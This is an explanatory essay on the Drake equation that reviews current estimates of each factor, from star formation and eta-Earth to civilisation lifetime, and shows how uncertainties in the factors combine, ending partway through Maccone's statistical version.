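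The Milky Way turns roughly 1 to 2 solar masses of gas into stars each year (a solar mass is the mass of the Sun). Astronomers calculate this rate from measurements of massive young stars, or of the gas and dust from which stars form. They can't count all the new stars directly because dust hides much of the galaxy and small stars are faint.

Elia, Molinari and colleagues (2022), in *The Star Formation Rate of the Milky Way as seen by Herschel*, used an infrared survey of dense, star-forming gas clumps. They estimated each clump's star formation rate from its mass, and nearly 30,000 clumps added up to 1.7 solar masses a year. Another 5,532 clumps had no known distance, and therefore no known mass. The team assigned them random distances that followed the pattern of the others, which brought the total to 2.0 ± 0.7 solar masses a year.

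Newer estimates are somewhat lower but within that range. *Gravitational Binding and Star Formation in Molecular Clouds of the Milky Way* (2025) gives 1.5 ± 0.5 solar masses a year. *The Milky Way Joins the Extragalactic World* (Evans, Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses a total of 1.41, based on the infrared glow of dust near young stars.

The lowest recent estimate of the galaxy's star formation rate is 0.67 solar masses per year, from Quintana, Wright and Martínez García (2025), *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc*. They counted 24,706 hot stars within about 3,300 light-years of the Sun, worked out how much star formation would produce that many, and scaled the result up about 230-fold to cover the whole galaxy. The stated error is only +0.09 or −0.01, but the scaling assumes that the middle of the galaxy has a large hole with no such stars. A smaller hole would raise their supernova rate by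 about 50%, and presumably their star formation rate too. They also list an earlier estimate of 3.3, so the methods disagree by up to a factor of five, far more than most of the error bars suggest.

The Drake equation uses the number of stars formed each year, not their total mass. A new star has about half the Sun's mass on average, because small stars far outnumber large ones. So 2 solar masses a year make about four stars, and 1.41 make about three. The full range, 0.67 to 3.3 solar masses, gives between one and seven stars. Astronomers who detect only the massive stars have to assume how many small ones formed with them. Assuming more small stars raises the total mass and lowers the average mass, and both changes increase the estimated number of stars.

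Three or four stars form each year, counting all types. The best planet data are for Sun-like stars. If these make up 10% of the total, as Prantzos assumed, only 0.3 or 0.4 Sun-like stars form each year.

### The fraction of stars with planets, $f_p$

In 1961 nobody had found a planet around another ordinary star. Astronomers now think nearly every star has at least one, so $f_p$ is close to 1. Gertz cites two kinds of evidence for this. The first is that images of very young stars consistently show discs of material around them, where planets presumably form. The second comes from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that watched more than 150,000 stars from 2009 to 2013 for transits, the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. Astronomers have also used microlensing, in which the gravity of a star and its planets briefly magnifies a more distant star, to estimate an average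 of at least one planet per star, although some stars may have several and others none.

Neilson (2026), in *Indigenizing the Drake Equation*, gives a much lower figure, with about 20% of stars appearing to host planets. This is probably because transit surveys detect only some kinds of planets. The Kepler team required three transits in 1,420 days of observations, so they could not detect any planet that takes more than 710 days to orbit. Jupiter takes 12 years, so a similar survey of the Sun would have missed it and everything beyond it, and quite possibly the small inner planets too. The share of stars with detectable planets is therefore a lower limit for $f_p$.

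### Rocky planets in the habitable zone

Astronomers estimate eta-Earth instead of $n_e$. Here, eta-Earth means the average number of rocky planets in the habitable zone per star. This average includes stars without planets, so it already includes the factor $f_p$. Multiplying it by Neilson's 20% would make the answer five times too small.

*The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable Zone Planets Around Solar-Like Stars* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2020) provides a widely used estimate for planets with 0.5 to 1.5 times the Earth's radius, around stars with surface temperatures between 4,800 and 6,300 K (the Sun's is about 5,800 K). It estimates 0.37 to 0.60 such planets per star with conservative limits for the habitable zone, and 0.58 to 0.88 with more optimistic limits.

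The two ends of each range reflect different assumptions about the planets that Kepler missed. The Kepler team had added artificial transits to the data and checked how many their software recovered, but only for orbits of up to 500 days. For longer orbits, Bryson and colleagues assumed either that the recovery rate stayed the same as at 500 days, which gives 0.37, or that it dropped straight to zero, which gives 0.60. The actual recovery rate is somewhere in between and probably closer to the second case, since Kepler's chance of recording three transits falls to zero at 710 days.

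Each end also has a wide error range, 0.16 to 0.85 for the 0.37 and 0.24 to 1.50 for the 0.60. These are 68% intervals, so by the team's estimate there is about a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside them. The ranges are wide mainly because there are few planets to work from. Only nine of the 4,034 candidates in Kepler's final catalogue have a radius of 1.5 Earths or less and orbit near the habitable zone.

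Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating $\eta_\oplus$ is Difficult*, explain why the Kepler telescope detected so few Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars. The mission's designers expected most of these stars to be as steady in brightness as the Sun, but most vary more, which hides small transits. A flaw in the electronics, together with temperature changes as the telescope orbited the Sun, also created false signals that repeated about every 372 days, close to the period of a planet like Earth. Four more years of observation would have made up for much of this, but in 2013 the telescope lost the ability to point steadily at the same stars.

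The data include so few planets that a single one can change the estimate substantially. Removing one borderline planet cut the team's estimate in half, and removing two cut it to a third. Correcting for false detections lowered an earlier estimate from 0.30 to 0.13. Published values for eta-Earth span two orders of magnitude, and the 2025 paper does not recommend one.

The newest estimates are much lower than 0.37. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.084 planets per star with conservative limits, then corrects for companion stars that Kepler could not separate from its targets. A companion's light makes a transit look shallower, so astronomers miss some small planets and underestimate the size of others. The team took sharper images of 198 Kepler stars and found close companions around 40 of them,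 or 20%. Using that rate to correct for missed planets raises the estimate to 0.099. If 45% of the stars have companions, as is typical of Sun-like stars, the estimate rises to 0.123.

These figures are three to seven times lower than those from 2020, but Bergsten and colleagues set the minimum planet size at 0.7 Earth radii instead of 0.5. According to the 2025 paper, lowering the minimum from 0.75 to 0.5 more than doubled the estimate in another analysis, so the difference in minimum size could explain a good part of the gap.

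The rest probably comes from extrapolation. Bergsten and colleagues fitted their model to planets with orbits of 2 to 100 days and extended the trend to orbits of 363 to 811 days. The 2020 team used planets in and around the habitable zone, but most of those were larger than 1.5 Earth radii and probably not rocky. Either sample may be a poor guide to rocky planets in the habitable zone. Many small planets close to their stars seem to be the remains of larger ones that lost their atmospheres. When researchers left such planets out of an earlier analysis, their estimate of eta-Earth fell by a factor of four to eight. Bergsten and colleagues allow for this by letting the mix of planet sizes change with distance from the star, but they cannot check the result at habitable-zone distances.

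The 2020 and 2026 estimates of eta-Earth, including their error bars, range from about 0.05 to 1.5 planets per star. The newer work supports the lower half of that range. Two planned telescopes, Europe's PLATO and China's Earth 2.0, should each find between 10 and 20 small planets in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars, which would more than double the present sample.

### Why the habitable zone is not enough

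Whether a planet is in the habitable zone depends on its distance from its star, but it also needs the right atmosphere to have liquid water. The Earth would be frozen without the warming effect of its atmosphere. Astronomers usually calculate the zone for a planet with an atmosphere like the Earth's, and they rarely know whether a real planet has one. Gertz points out that the Moon is as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but has no atmosphere and no life.

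Small planets also have trouble holding on to an atmosphere. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) puts the minimum mass for a habitable planet at around 0.3 Earth masses. Mars has about half the Earth's radius but only a tenth of its mass, and it has lost most of its air. The 2020 estimate of 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star includes planets as small as Mars, so it probably counts some that are too small to be habitable.

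The zone can also exclude habitable planets. When life began on Earth, at least 3.8 billion years ago, the Sun was only 70–75% as bright as it is now. Gertz notes that a calculation using today's atmosphere would have placed Earth outside the zone, with frozen oceans. The early atmosphere had more greenhouse gases, which kept the planet warm. *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation of 187 Kepler Habitable-Zone* (2026) makes both points, and adds that astronomers have not yet found a true twin of Earth around a Sun-like star.

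To get $f_p \times n_e$ from eta-Earth, one has to multiply by the share of rocky planets in the habitable zone that are actually habitable, then add the habitable places outside the zone. Astronomers have measured neither quantity.

### The chance that life begins, $f_l$

We know for certain only that $f_l$ is more than zero, as Neilson says. Chemists have never seen life begin, and nobody has found life that started anywhere but on Earth. A simple model shows how widely the possible values of $f_l$ range.

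Suppose that life starts at random on a suitable planet, at an average rate of $\lambda$ times per cubic metre of suitable water per year. If the planet has V cubic metres of such water for t years, the expected number of times that life starts is $\lambda V t$. The chance that it starts at least once is

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

The same reasoning gave $e^{-N}$ as the chance of an empty galaxy, and here it applies to a single planet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use this model in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and let the rate vary over dozens of orders of magnitude.

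For example, the Earth's oceans contain about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water. Over a billion years, that makes V × t about 1.3 × 10²⁷. If $\lambda$ is 10⁻²⁷, life should start 1.3 times on average, and $f_l$ is 73%. A rate 100 times higher makes life practically certain to begin, while a rate 100 times lower gives an $f_l$ of only 1.3%. At still lower rates, $f_l$ falls in proportion to the rate.

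The time is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate, since most suitable planets probably have between a hundred million and ten billion years for life to begin. The volume, V, is much harder to estimate. If life can begin anywhere in the ocean, V is about 10¹⁸ cubic metres, but if it needs shallow ponds that dry out now and then, V might be a million cubic metres, a trillion times less.

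The rate is even more uncertain. According to one popular hypothesis, life began with a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that could copy itself. RNA is a chain built from four kinds of unit, so there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible chains of 40 units and about 10⁶⁰ of 100 units. Suppose that the first self-copying chain formed by chance and that only one sequence would work. The rate would then be about 10³⁶ times lower if the chain had to be 100 units long instead of 40. Nobody knows how long the chain had to be or how many sequences would have worked, and some unknown chemical process could have made useful chains much more common than chance would.

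In this model, $f_l$ rises from 1% to 99% as $\lambda V t$ rises from 0.01 to about 5, a range of less than three orders of magnitude. If the rate is uncertain by 30 or more orders of magnitude, $\lambda V t$ is unlikely to fall in that range, so life probably begins on almost all suitable planets or on almost none. People who use a moderate value such as 0.1 may mean that they are 10% confident life begins easily. That is a reasonable opinion, but life beginning on 10% of suitable planets is among the less likely outcomes.

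The model is a simplification. Life might depend more on a rare kind of planet than on a lucky accident. $f_l$ would then be the share of planets with the right conditions, and moderate values would be more plausible, but no one has measured that share either.

### The chance that intelligence evolves, $f_i$

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be extremely unlikely, because only one of the billions of species that have lived on Earth has developed it to our level. Some people have used this argument to set $f_i$ at about one in a billion.

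That conversion is a mistake, because Mayr was counting species while $f_i$ is a fraction of planets. If each species has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming intelligent and a planet produces a billion species, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

So Mayr's observation is equally compatible with intelligence evolving on most planets that have life and on only one in a trillion of them, since we could only have evolved on a planet where it did.

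Mayr's opponents point to convergent evolution, in which distantly related species evolve similar features independently. Eyes evolved many times, and insects, birds and bats each evolved wings. Apes, dolphins, crows and octopuses all solve difficult problems, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and the others lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. If natural selection has favored cleverness in several separate groups, perhaps it would do so on most planets with animals.

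The argument is a good one for planets with animals, but $f_i$ is the fraction of all planets with life, including those with only microbes, on which intelligence evolves. Life on Earth consisted of simple single cells for well over a billion years before complex cells appeared, and all animals, plants and fungi descend from a single origin of complex cells. If that step is rare, $f_i$ could be tiny even if clever animals are common wherever there are animals. Convergence is also weaker evidence for the kind of intelligence that builds radio telescopes, which has evolved only once. Australia and South America were both isolated for tens of millions of years and had plenty of mammals, but neither produced a technological species of its own.

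The planetary scientist Pascal Lee of the SETI Institute proposes 0.0002 for $f_i$, dividing the roughly one million years since *Homo erectus* by the Earth's age of 4.6 billion years. The result is the fraction of the Earth's history with intelligent life, whereas $f_i$ is the fraction of living planets that ever produce it. Lee's number resembles the $f_L$ in Sagan's version of the equation, and using it for $f_i$ and then multiplying by $L$ counts the effect of time twice.

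Neilson objects to the definition of intelligence because it excludes every species except humans. Neilson counts other animals as intelligent and sets $f_i$ to 1. This is valid if $f_c$ is then defined as the fraction of all planets with life that develop detectable technology, since the chain rule lets us choose where one factor ends and the next begins. The change only moves the small value from $f_i$ to $f_c$.

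### The chance of detectable technology, $f_c$

The Green Bank meeting's guess of 0.1 to 0.2 for $f_c$ is not based on data, and the value depends on what counts as detectable. Astronomers can recognise a technology only if its effects differ from anything natural. Neilson gives the example of radio signals, which usually cover a much narrower range of wavelengths when they come from a transmitter than when they come from nature. Other possible signs of technology include laser light and Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical structures built around a star to collect its energy.

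Whether a signal is detectable also depends on its distance and on the telescope. With today's radio telescopes, we could detect Earth's own everyday transmissions from only about one light-year away, and the nearest star is more than four light-years away. We would therefore miss the ordinary broadcasts of a civilisation exactly like ours on a planet around that star. Someone with slightly better equipment might well detect us, and a powerful beam aimed at another star would carry much farther than a broadcast.

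$f_c$ and L need the same definition of detectable. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a strong signal towards a distant star cluster. If a deliberate message of that kind is what counts, humanity counts towards $f_c$, but the transmission lasted only about three minutes. If radio leakage counts, L is many decades, but a listener would have to be close by or have a much larger telescope. Combining the range of the Arecibo message with the duration of leakage would describe a civilisation far easier to find than ours.

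Neilson suggests that technologies designed to have little effect on nature could be sophisticated but undetectable to us. Neilson also argues that societies such as the Mi'kmaw, Inuit and Salish nations are civilisations, and that $f_c$ would be much higher if we counted them. This is a fair criticism of the word "civilisation", but the higher value would make the equation estimate the number of all societies in the galaxy, not just those astronomers could find.

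Gertz would drop the individual factors and keep only $f_d$, the fraction of technological life that is detectable by any means. He concedes that his replacement can't be used to calculate N either. We know of one planet with technology, our own, and from it we can infer only that $f_c$ is not zero.

### How long civilisations stay detectable, L

Estimates of L range from a few hundred years to billions of years. The science writer Michael Shermer got a low estimate of 420 years by averaging the lifespans of sixty historical civilisations. The average for the 28 that came after the Roman Empire was 304 years. But when an empire falls, the next society usually keeps most of its technology. Rome's successors went on building and writing, and the fall of a modern state would not necessarily stop its neighbours from transmitting. None of the sixty civilisations could have sent a signal to another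 star, so Shermer's sample has no examples of the signalling lifetime that L measures.

Neilson estimates L at about a century for our own kind of civilisation, based partly on how quickly we change our methods of communication. But we have been detectable for about a century at most and still are, so that period is only a lower limit on L for us. Neilson contrasts our civilisation with Indigenous peoples, who have lived in Australia for at least 60,000 years. Their history shows that human societies can last a very long time, but not that societies with radio transmitters can.

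The astrobiologist David Grinspoon argues for a high value of L, because a sufficiently advanced civilisation might learn to survive every threat and then last indefinitely. He proposes replacing L with $f_{IC} \times T$, where $f_{IC}$ is the fraction of civilisations that become immortal in this sense and T is the time since the first one did. If 1% of civilisations became immortal and the first appeared five billion years ago, the product would be 50 million years. The number of civilisations would never reach a steady state, because immortal ones would keep accumulating. Neither Grinspoon nor Shermer has evidence on whether a civilisation can become immortal.

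Shermer and Grinspoon could even both be right, because L is a mean. Suppose that 99% of civilisations last 100 years and the other 1% last 100 million years. Then

$$L = 0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}099 \text{ years}$$

The median is 100 years, but the mean is about a million, and the short-lived 99% contribute only 99 years of it.

In such a galaxy, long-lived civilisations accumulate. If one new civilisation appears every century, then on average about one short-lived civilisation exists at any time. A long-lived one appears only once every 10,000 years, but each lasts for 100 million years, so about 10,000 of them exist at once. Nearly all the civilisations that exist at any given time are therefore long-lived, even though only about one in a hundred of those that form is.

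So even good data about typical civilisations would not determine L. Suppose we learned the full histories of 100 civilisations drawn at random from this example. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them would be long-lived, and we would then estimate L at 100 years, which is 10,000 times too low. If one civilisation in a million lasted a billion years, that alone would add 1,000 years to the mean, more than twice Shermer's estimate.

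### The current ranges

The table uses the same definitions as above, with the star formation rate converted to stars.

| Factor | Range | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R_*$ | 1 to 7 stars of all types per year, most likely 3 or 4 | measurements by several methods |
| $f_p$ | close to 1 | detected planets, with an allowance for those that surveys miss |
| $n_e$ | 0.05 to 1.5 rocky planets in the habitable zone per Sun-like star, of which an unknown share are habitable | extrapolation from a few small planets and many unlike Earth |
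| $f_l$ | from almost 0 to 1 | a model whose main input, the rate at which life starts, is unknown |
| $f_i$ | from almost 0 to 1 | arguments from evolution on one planet |
| $f_c$ | from almost 0 to 1, depending on what counts as detectable | one example, ourselves |
| L | about 100 years to billions of years | one unfinished example, and comparisons with past societies |

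## How does an error in one factor change the answer?

If any one of the seven factors is ten times too high, N is ten times too high, even if the other six are exact. For example, the lowest Green Bank values give an N of 20 civilisations. Cutting L from 1,000 years to 100 reduces N to 2, and so does cutting $f_c$ from 0.1 to 0.01.

Because the Drake equation multiplies its factors, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the answer tenfold, whether that factor is a fraction of 0.0001 or a lifetime of a million years. In a sum, a tenfold error in a small term may barely change the total. A family that underestimates its coffee bill tenfold can still get its yearly budget nearly right, because rent and food make up most of it.

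N is proportional to each factor, but not always to the quantities from which people estimate the factors. For example, a tenfold error in the rate at which life starts hardly changes N if life is practically certain to begin on a suitable planet at either rate, but it changes N by a factor of nearly ten if life rarely begins on such planets.

### Sagan's calculation

Carl Sagan's estimate in *Cosmos* is a good example, because he changed one factor and left the others alone. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010) reprints the passage in full. Sagan started from the number of stars and rounded as he went:

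| Factor | Sagan's value | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| stars in the galaxy | 400 billion | 400 billion stars |
| fraction with planets | 1/3 | 130 billion planetary systems |
| suitable planets in each system | 2 | 300 billion suitable planets |
| fraction on which life begins | 1/3 | 100 billion planets with life |
| fraction of those that produce a technical civilisation | 1/100 | 1 billion planets |

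The remaining factor is $f_L$, the share of a planet's lifetime with such a civilisation. The Earth has had radio astronomy for a few decades out of several billion years, so its share so far is less than one in 100 million. If civilisations typically destroy themselves at about our stage, N is about 10. Sagan then supposed that 1% of them survive and last about as long as their planets, which makes $f_L$ about 1/100 and N about 10 million. Both $f_L$ and N rose a millionfold, while the other factors in the table stayed the same.

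Sagan concluded that the main uncertainty lies in "economics and politics and what, on Earth, we call human nature". His calculation supports this only because he held the other factors fixed. If life began on one suitable planet in a billion instead of one in three, N would be about 0.03 even with the optimistic value of $f_L$. He chose 1/3 partly because experiments readily make the building blocks of life, but those experiments are weak evidence of how often the blocks assemble into something alive. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* also calls the lifetime one of the most critical factors. N is equally sensitive to all seven factors, so one can be more critical than the others only if we know it less well.

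Sagan found the same spread in an earlier paper, *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (Sagan, 1963). He assumed ten new stars a year, set the next three factors to 1 and set both $f_i$ and $f_c$ to 0.1, so N was 0.1 × L. A lifetime under 100 years gave fewer than 10 civilisations, and one over 100 million years gave more than 10 million. He thought it "more reasonable" that at least a few per cent survive, so he adopted an average lifetime of 10 million years, which gave an N of a million.

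In the same paper, he pointed out that L might itself depend on N, for example if civilisations teach one another how to avoid destroying themselves. An error in another factor could then cause a proportionally larger error in N. In the earlier example, where each neighbour adds 50 years to a civilisation's lifetime, N was 20. If civilisations appeared 50% more often, N would be 60, whereas it would be 30 if L stayed fixed.

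Errors in N also affect plans for a search. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, published in *Cosmic Search*, Sagan called such estimates "little better than guesses" but then assumed a million civilisations. With up to 250 billion stars in the galaxy, that is one civilisation for every 250,000 stars, so he thought astronomers would have to examine several hundred thousand stars to find one. They had examined fewer than 1,000 when he wrote. If N were 10, there would be one civilisation for every 25 billion stars, and a search of that size would almost certainly fail.

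The distance to the nearest civilisation is less sensitive. In the Defense Intelligence Agency paper it is 28,845 light-years divided by the cube root of N, so a thousand civilisations would be about 2,885 light-years apart and a million about 288. A thousandfold error in N changes the distance only tenfold. (In a flat galaxy, such as the disc that Prantzos uses, the distance depends on the square root of N and would change about 32-fold.)

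### Adding up the errors

Usually several factors are wrong at once. Logarithms make it easier to see how their errors combine, because they turn a product into a sum:

$$\log N = \log R_* + \log f_p + \log n_e + \log f_l + \log f_i + \log f_c + \log L$$

A factor that is ten times too high adds 1 to the sum of the base-10 logarithms, and one that is ten times too low subtracts 1. A factor that is three times too high or too low adds or subtracts about 0.477.

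If the errors are independent, their squares add. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a logarithm, which is roughly the typical size of the error in it. Then

$$\sigma_N^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_7^2$$

The square of a + b is a² + b² + 2ab. If a and b are independent errors that each average zero, their product ab also averages zero, so only the squares contribute to the average of (a + b)².

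This is the standard rule in laboratories. The international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) gives a version for small errors, where percentages can replace logarithms. If one factor is uncertain by 10% and another by 20%, their product is uncertain by √(10² + 20²), or about 22%. The percentage version fails for errors as large as those in the Drake equation, but the logarithmic version still works.

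Suppose that each of the seven factors is uncertain by a factor of 3. Then

$$\sigma_N = \sqrt{7 \times 0.477^2} = 1.26$$

and 10 to the power of 1.26 is about 18. So N is uncertain by a factor of about 18. If all seven factors were three times too high, N would be 3⁷ = 2,187 times too high, but that is unlikely. To see how unlikely, suppose that each factor is either exactly three times too high or exactly three times too low, with equal chances:

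| Errors in each direction | N is wrong by a factor of | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 3 | 3 | 55% |
| 5 and 2 | 27 | 33% |
| 6 and 1 | 243 | 11% |
| 7 and 0 | 2,187 | 1.6% |

### The worst-known factor

Suppose one of the seven is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and the other six still by 3. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and its square is 9. The squared logarithms for the other six add up to only 1.37. The total is 10.37 and its square root is 3.22, so N is uncertain by a factor of 10^3.22, or about 1,660.

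If scientists knew the six better-known factors exactly, N would still be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. If they instead reduced the largest uncertainty from a factor of 1,000 to 100 and learned nothing else, N would be uncertain by a factor of about 207.

The star formation rate of 2.0 ± 0.7 solar masses a year is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. The 2020 estimate of 0.37 rocky planets in the habitable zone per star, with an error range of 0.16 to 0.85, is uncertain by a factor of 2.3 in each direction. Their product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, and a perfect measurement of star formation would only reduce that to 2.3.

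For the whole equation, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how many orders of magnitude our present uncertainty about each factor covers:

| Factor | Orders of magnitude | Square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R_*$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $f_p$ | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| $n_e$ | 2 | 4 |
| $f_l$ | 200 | 40,000 |
| $f_i$ | 3 | 9 |
| $f_c$ | 2 | 4 |
| L | 8.3 | 69 |

These are widths of ranges, not standard deviations, but they combine the same way if the ranges all have the same shape. The combined width is 200.2 orders of magnitude, almost all of it from $f_l$. Knowing the other six factors perfectly would reduce it to 200.

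The figure of 200 comes from the possibility that life needed an extremely improbable molecule, and many scientists would choose a much smaller one. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* says only that the ranges for the last four factors can span tens of orders of magnitude. But the astronomical factors make little difference even without $f_l$. The uncertainty in the other six factors combines to 9.4 orders of magnitude, mostly because of $L$, and perfect knowledge of $R_*$, $f_p$ and $n_e$ would reduce it only to 9.0.

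Decades of work on exoplanets, which are planets around other stars, have barely narrowed the range for N. Suppose $n_e$ was uncertain by four orders of magnitude before the first discoveries and is uncertain by two now. Leaving out $f_l$, that hundredfold improvement has reduced the combined range from 10.0 orders of magnitude to 9.4. With $f_l$ included, it has reduced a range of about 200 orders of magnitude by about 0.03. But if chemists could cut the range for $f_l$ from 200 orders of magnitude to 20, the range for N would shrink to about 22.

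Measuring one factor can move the whole range of estimates for N up or down. Sagan guessed that a third of stars have planets, and the answer now seems to be nearly all of them, which triples his N. If surveys had instead found that only one star in a billion has planets, N would have been small whatever the unknown fractions were. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter writes in a Space.com article that as long as the uncertainty of even one factor is unknown, "you haven't made any progress" on the rest, which is about right for the width of the range but not for its position. Neilson, who calls computing N "largely an academic exercise", values the equation as a reminder of what we don't know.

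Uncertainty in the factors also means that giving N to more than one significant figure is almost never justified. For example, if 1.41 solar masses of new stars form each year, the average star has half a solar mass, 10% of stars are similar to the Sun, and each of those has an average of 0.123 rocky planets in its habitable zone, then 0.0347 such planets form each year. With 0.1 for each of the three unknown fractions and a million years for L, N is 34.7. If N is uncertain by even a factor of 18, the plausible range runs from about 2 to about 600. The digits in 34.7 come from the measured factors, but the uncertainty in the guessed factors makes those digits meaningless. Sagan's rounding, without which his 10 civilisations would have been 8.9, was sensible for the same reason.

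### Errors that lean the same way

The rule of adding squares fails if the errors are related. If all seven estimates are twice the true values, N is 2⁷ = 128 times too high. An optimist who estimates every factor at twice its true value and a pessimist who estimates every factor at half its true value would get values of N that differ by a factor of 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

JCGM gives an example with ten resistors connected in series. A technician has calibrated each one against the same 1,000-ohm standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. The uncertainty for the whole series is 1 ohm, because if the standard is 0.1 ohm too high, so are all ten resistors. Adding the squares of the ten uncertainties and taking the square root would give only 0.32 ohms, because that method treats the errors as independent.

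Errors in the Drake equation's factors often share a source, the person choosing the values. Someone who thinks that nature tends towards complexity will probably choose high values for all of $f_l$, $f_i$ and $f_c$. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord observe that results seem to depend heavily on whether the writers are optimists or pessimists. They quote the historian of astronomy Steven Dick, who complained that each scientist brings "his own prejudices and assumptions to the problem".

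The effect can be large even if the errors are only partly related. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if two errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, $\rho$, then for seven equally uncertain factors

$$\sigma_N^2 = 7\sigma^2(1 + 6\rho)$$

If each term is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, N is uncertain by a factor of 18. A correlation of 0.2 between the errors raises this to about 75, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 330. At a correlation of 1 it is 2,187, so the worst case for independent errors becomes the typical one.

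Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treat the factors as uncorrelated in their main calculation. They tested two physical links between factors, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects. But a scientist's general optimism would push several estimates up together, even if the steps were unrelated.

### When errors cancel

People sometimes defend rough estimates by saying that overestimates and underestimates will cancel. The usual example is estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago, a puzzle associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. The estimate is made by multiplying and dividing guesses about the number of households, the share that own a piano, how often owners have it tuned and how many pianos a tuner can service in a year. If each of the four guesses is uncertain by a factor of 2, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4, and at worst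 by a factor of 16.

Errors partly cancel if they are independent and do not lean in one direction, but the answer is still less certain than any of the guesses that went into it. If each of seven factors is uncertain by a factor of 3, N is uncertain by a factor of about 18. If all seven were off by a factor of 3 in the direction that raises N, or all in the direction that lowers it, N would be off by a factor of 2,187.

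Errors also have to be of similar size to cancel. If L is 1,000 times too high, the other six factors together have to be 1,000 times too low. If each of them is uncertain by a factor of 3, their combined error is typically a factor of about 15, and the chance that they are together at least 1,000 times too low is around one in 200. The piano puzzle works because everyone has some experience of cities, pianos and working days, but nobody has comparable experience of how often life begins.

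The changes Sagan made between his two calculations nearly cancelled. Dividing the 400 billion stars in *Cosmos* by 10 billion years, the age of the galaxy in his 1963 paper, gives 40 stars a year, where he had earlier used ten. He also lowered $f_p$ from 1 to 1/3, raised $n_e$ from 1 to 2 and lowered $f_l$ from 1 to 1/3. These four values each changed by a factor of two to four, yet the product of the first six factors fell only from 0.1 to 0.089. This doesn't show that his errors cancelled, because both sets of estimates could be far from the truth. He used 1/100 for $f_i \times f_c$ both times, and if that was 10,000 times too high, so were both answers.

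### Error bars and opinions

A measurement's error bar describes how much the result would vary if someone repeated the work. A range for $f_i$ usually describes what several writers have guessed, and no observation determines how wide it should be. The rule of adding squares can be applied to both, but applying it to $f_i$ assumes that the range means something similar to an error bar.

JCGM allows uncertainty to be estimated from judgement as well as repeated observation, and says that judgement can be just as reliable when there are few observations. This judgement draws on earlier measurements, experience with the materials, or a manufacturer's specifications, and nothing of the kind exists for $f_l$.

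When only the limits of a quantity are known, JCGM suggests treating every value between them as equally likely. For example, a handbook gives the thermal expansion of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error of no more than 0.40, so the limits are 16.12 and 16.92. The advice is reasonable here because the limits differ by only 5%, and it hardly matters whether "equally likely" refers to equal steps in the value or equal percentage changes.

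For $f_l$, suppose the limits are 10⁻²⁰⁰ and 1. If intervals of equal width are equally likely, there is a 0.1% chance that $f_l$ is below 0.001. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 98.5%. Someone who knows only the limits could make either assumption, and the choice decides whether they expect life to be common or almost non-existent.

The widths are also uncertain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give $f_c$ a range of two orders of magnitude, based on published guesses between 0.01 and 1, but they admit that there are no clear arguments for that range. If the true uncertainty in $f_c$ were ten orders of magnitude, the combined range for the six factors other than $f_l$ would be 13.6 orders of magnitude instead of 9.4.

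## Does splitting the equation into more factors make it more reliable?

Splitting a factor helps only if the pieces are easier to estimate than the whole. Astronomers can measure the pieces that determine the supply of suitable planets, but nobody can yet measure the pieces of $f_l$ or $f_i$. Splitting also tends to make the estimate of N look more certain than it is, and often makes it too low.

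People have proposed adding factors to the equation for decades. Maccone, in *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically*, mentions a 1980 proposal for a factor covering the colonisation of other stars, and a 2004 request for several about the planets of Sun-like stars. Molina Molina (2019), in *Searching for a standard Drake equation*, complains that results are hard to compare because authors use different sets of factors. He derives a general form with any number of levels. His own version has 11 factors, or 21 with all his suggested subdivisions, such as the fraction of intelligent species that take up farming.

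The chain rule of probability lets us split a factor into several. If 5% of living planets produce intelligence, that 5% could equal the 20% that produce animals times the 25% of those that go on to produce intelligence. The true values multiply to the same N either way, so splitting can change only the estimates.

### Maccone's statistical Drake equation

Claudio Maccone, of the International Academy of Astronautics, objected that the equation uses single numbers without error bars. The Defense Intelligence Agency paper that reprints Sagan's calculation is an introduction to his alternative, the "statistical Drake equation", which he presented in 2008. It has five steps:

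1. He replaced each single value with a random variable that has a mean and a standard deviation.
2. He gave each variable a uniform distribution, in which all values between two limits are equally likely. The limits are √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations below and above the mean. Among all distributions between two fixed limits, the uniform one has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
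3. He took logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.
4. He applied the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows the bell curve, whatever the distribution of each quantity, as long as none of them dominates the sum.
5. If the logarithm of N follows the bell curve, N itself follows a lognormal distribution, which has a peak at low values and a long tail of high ones.

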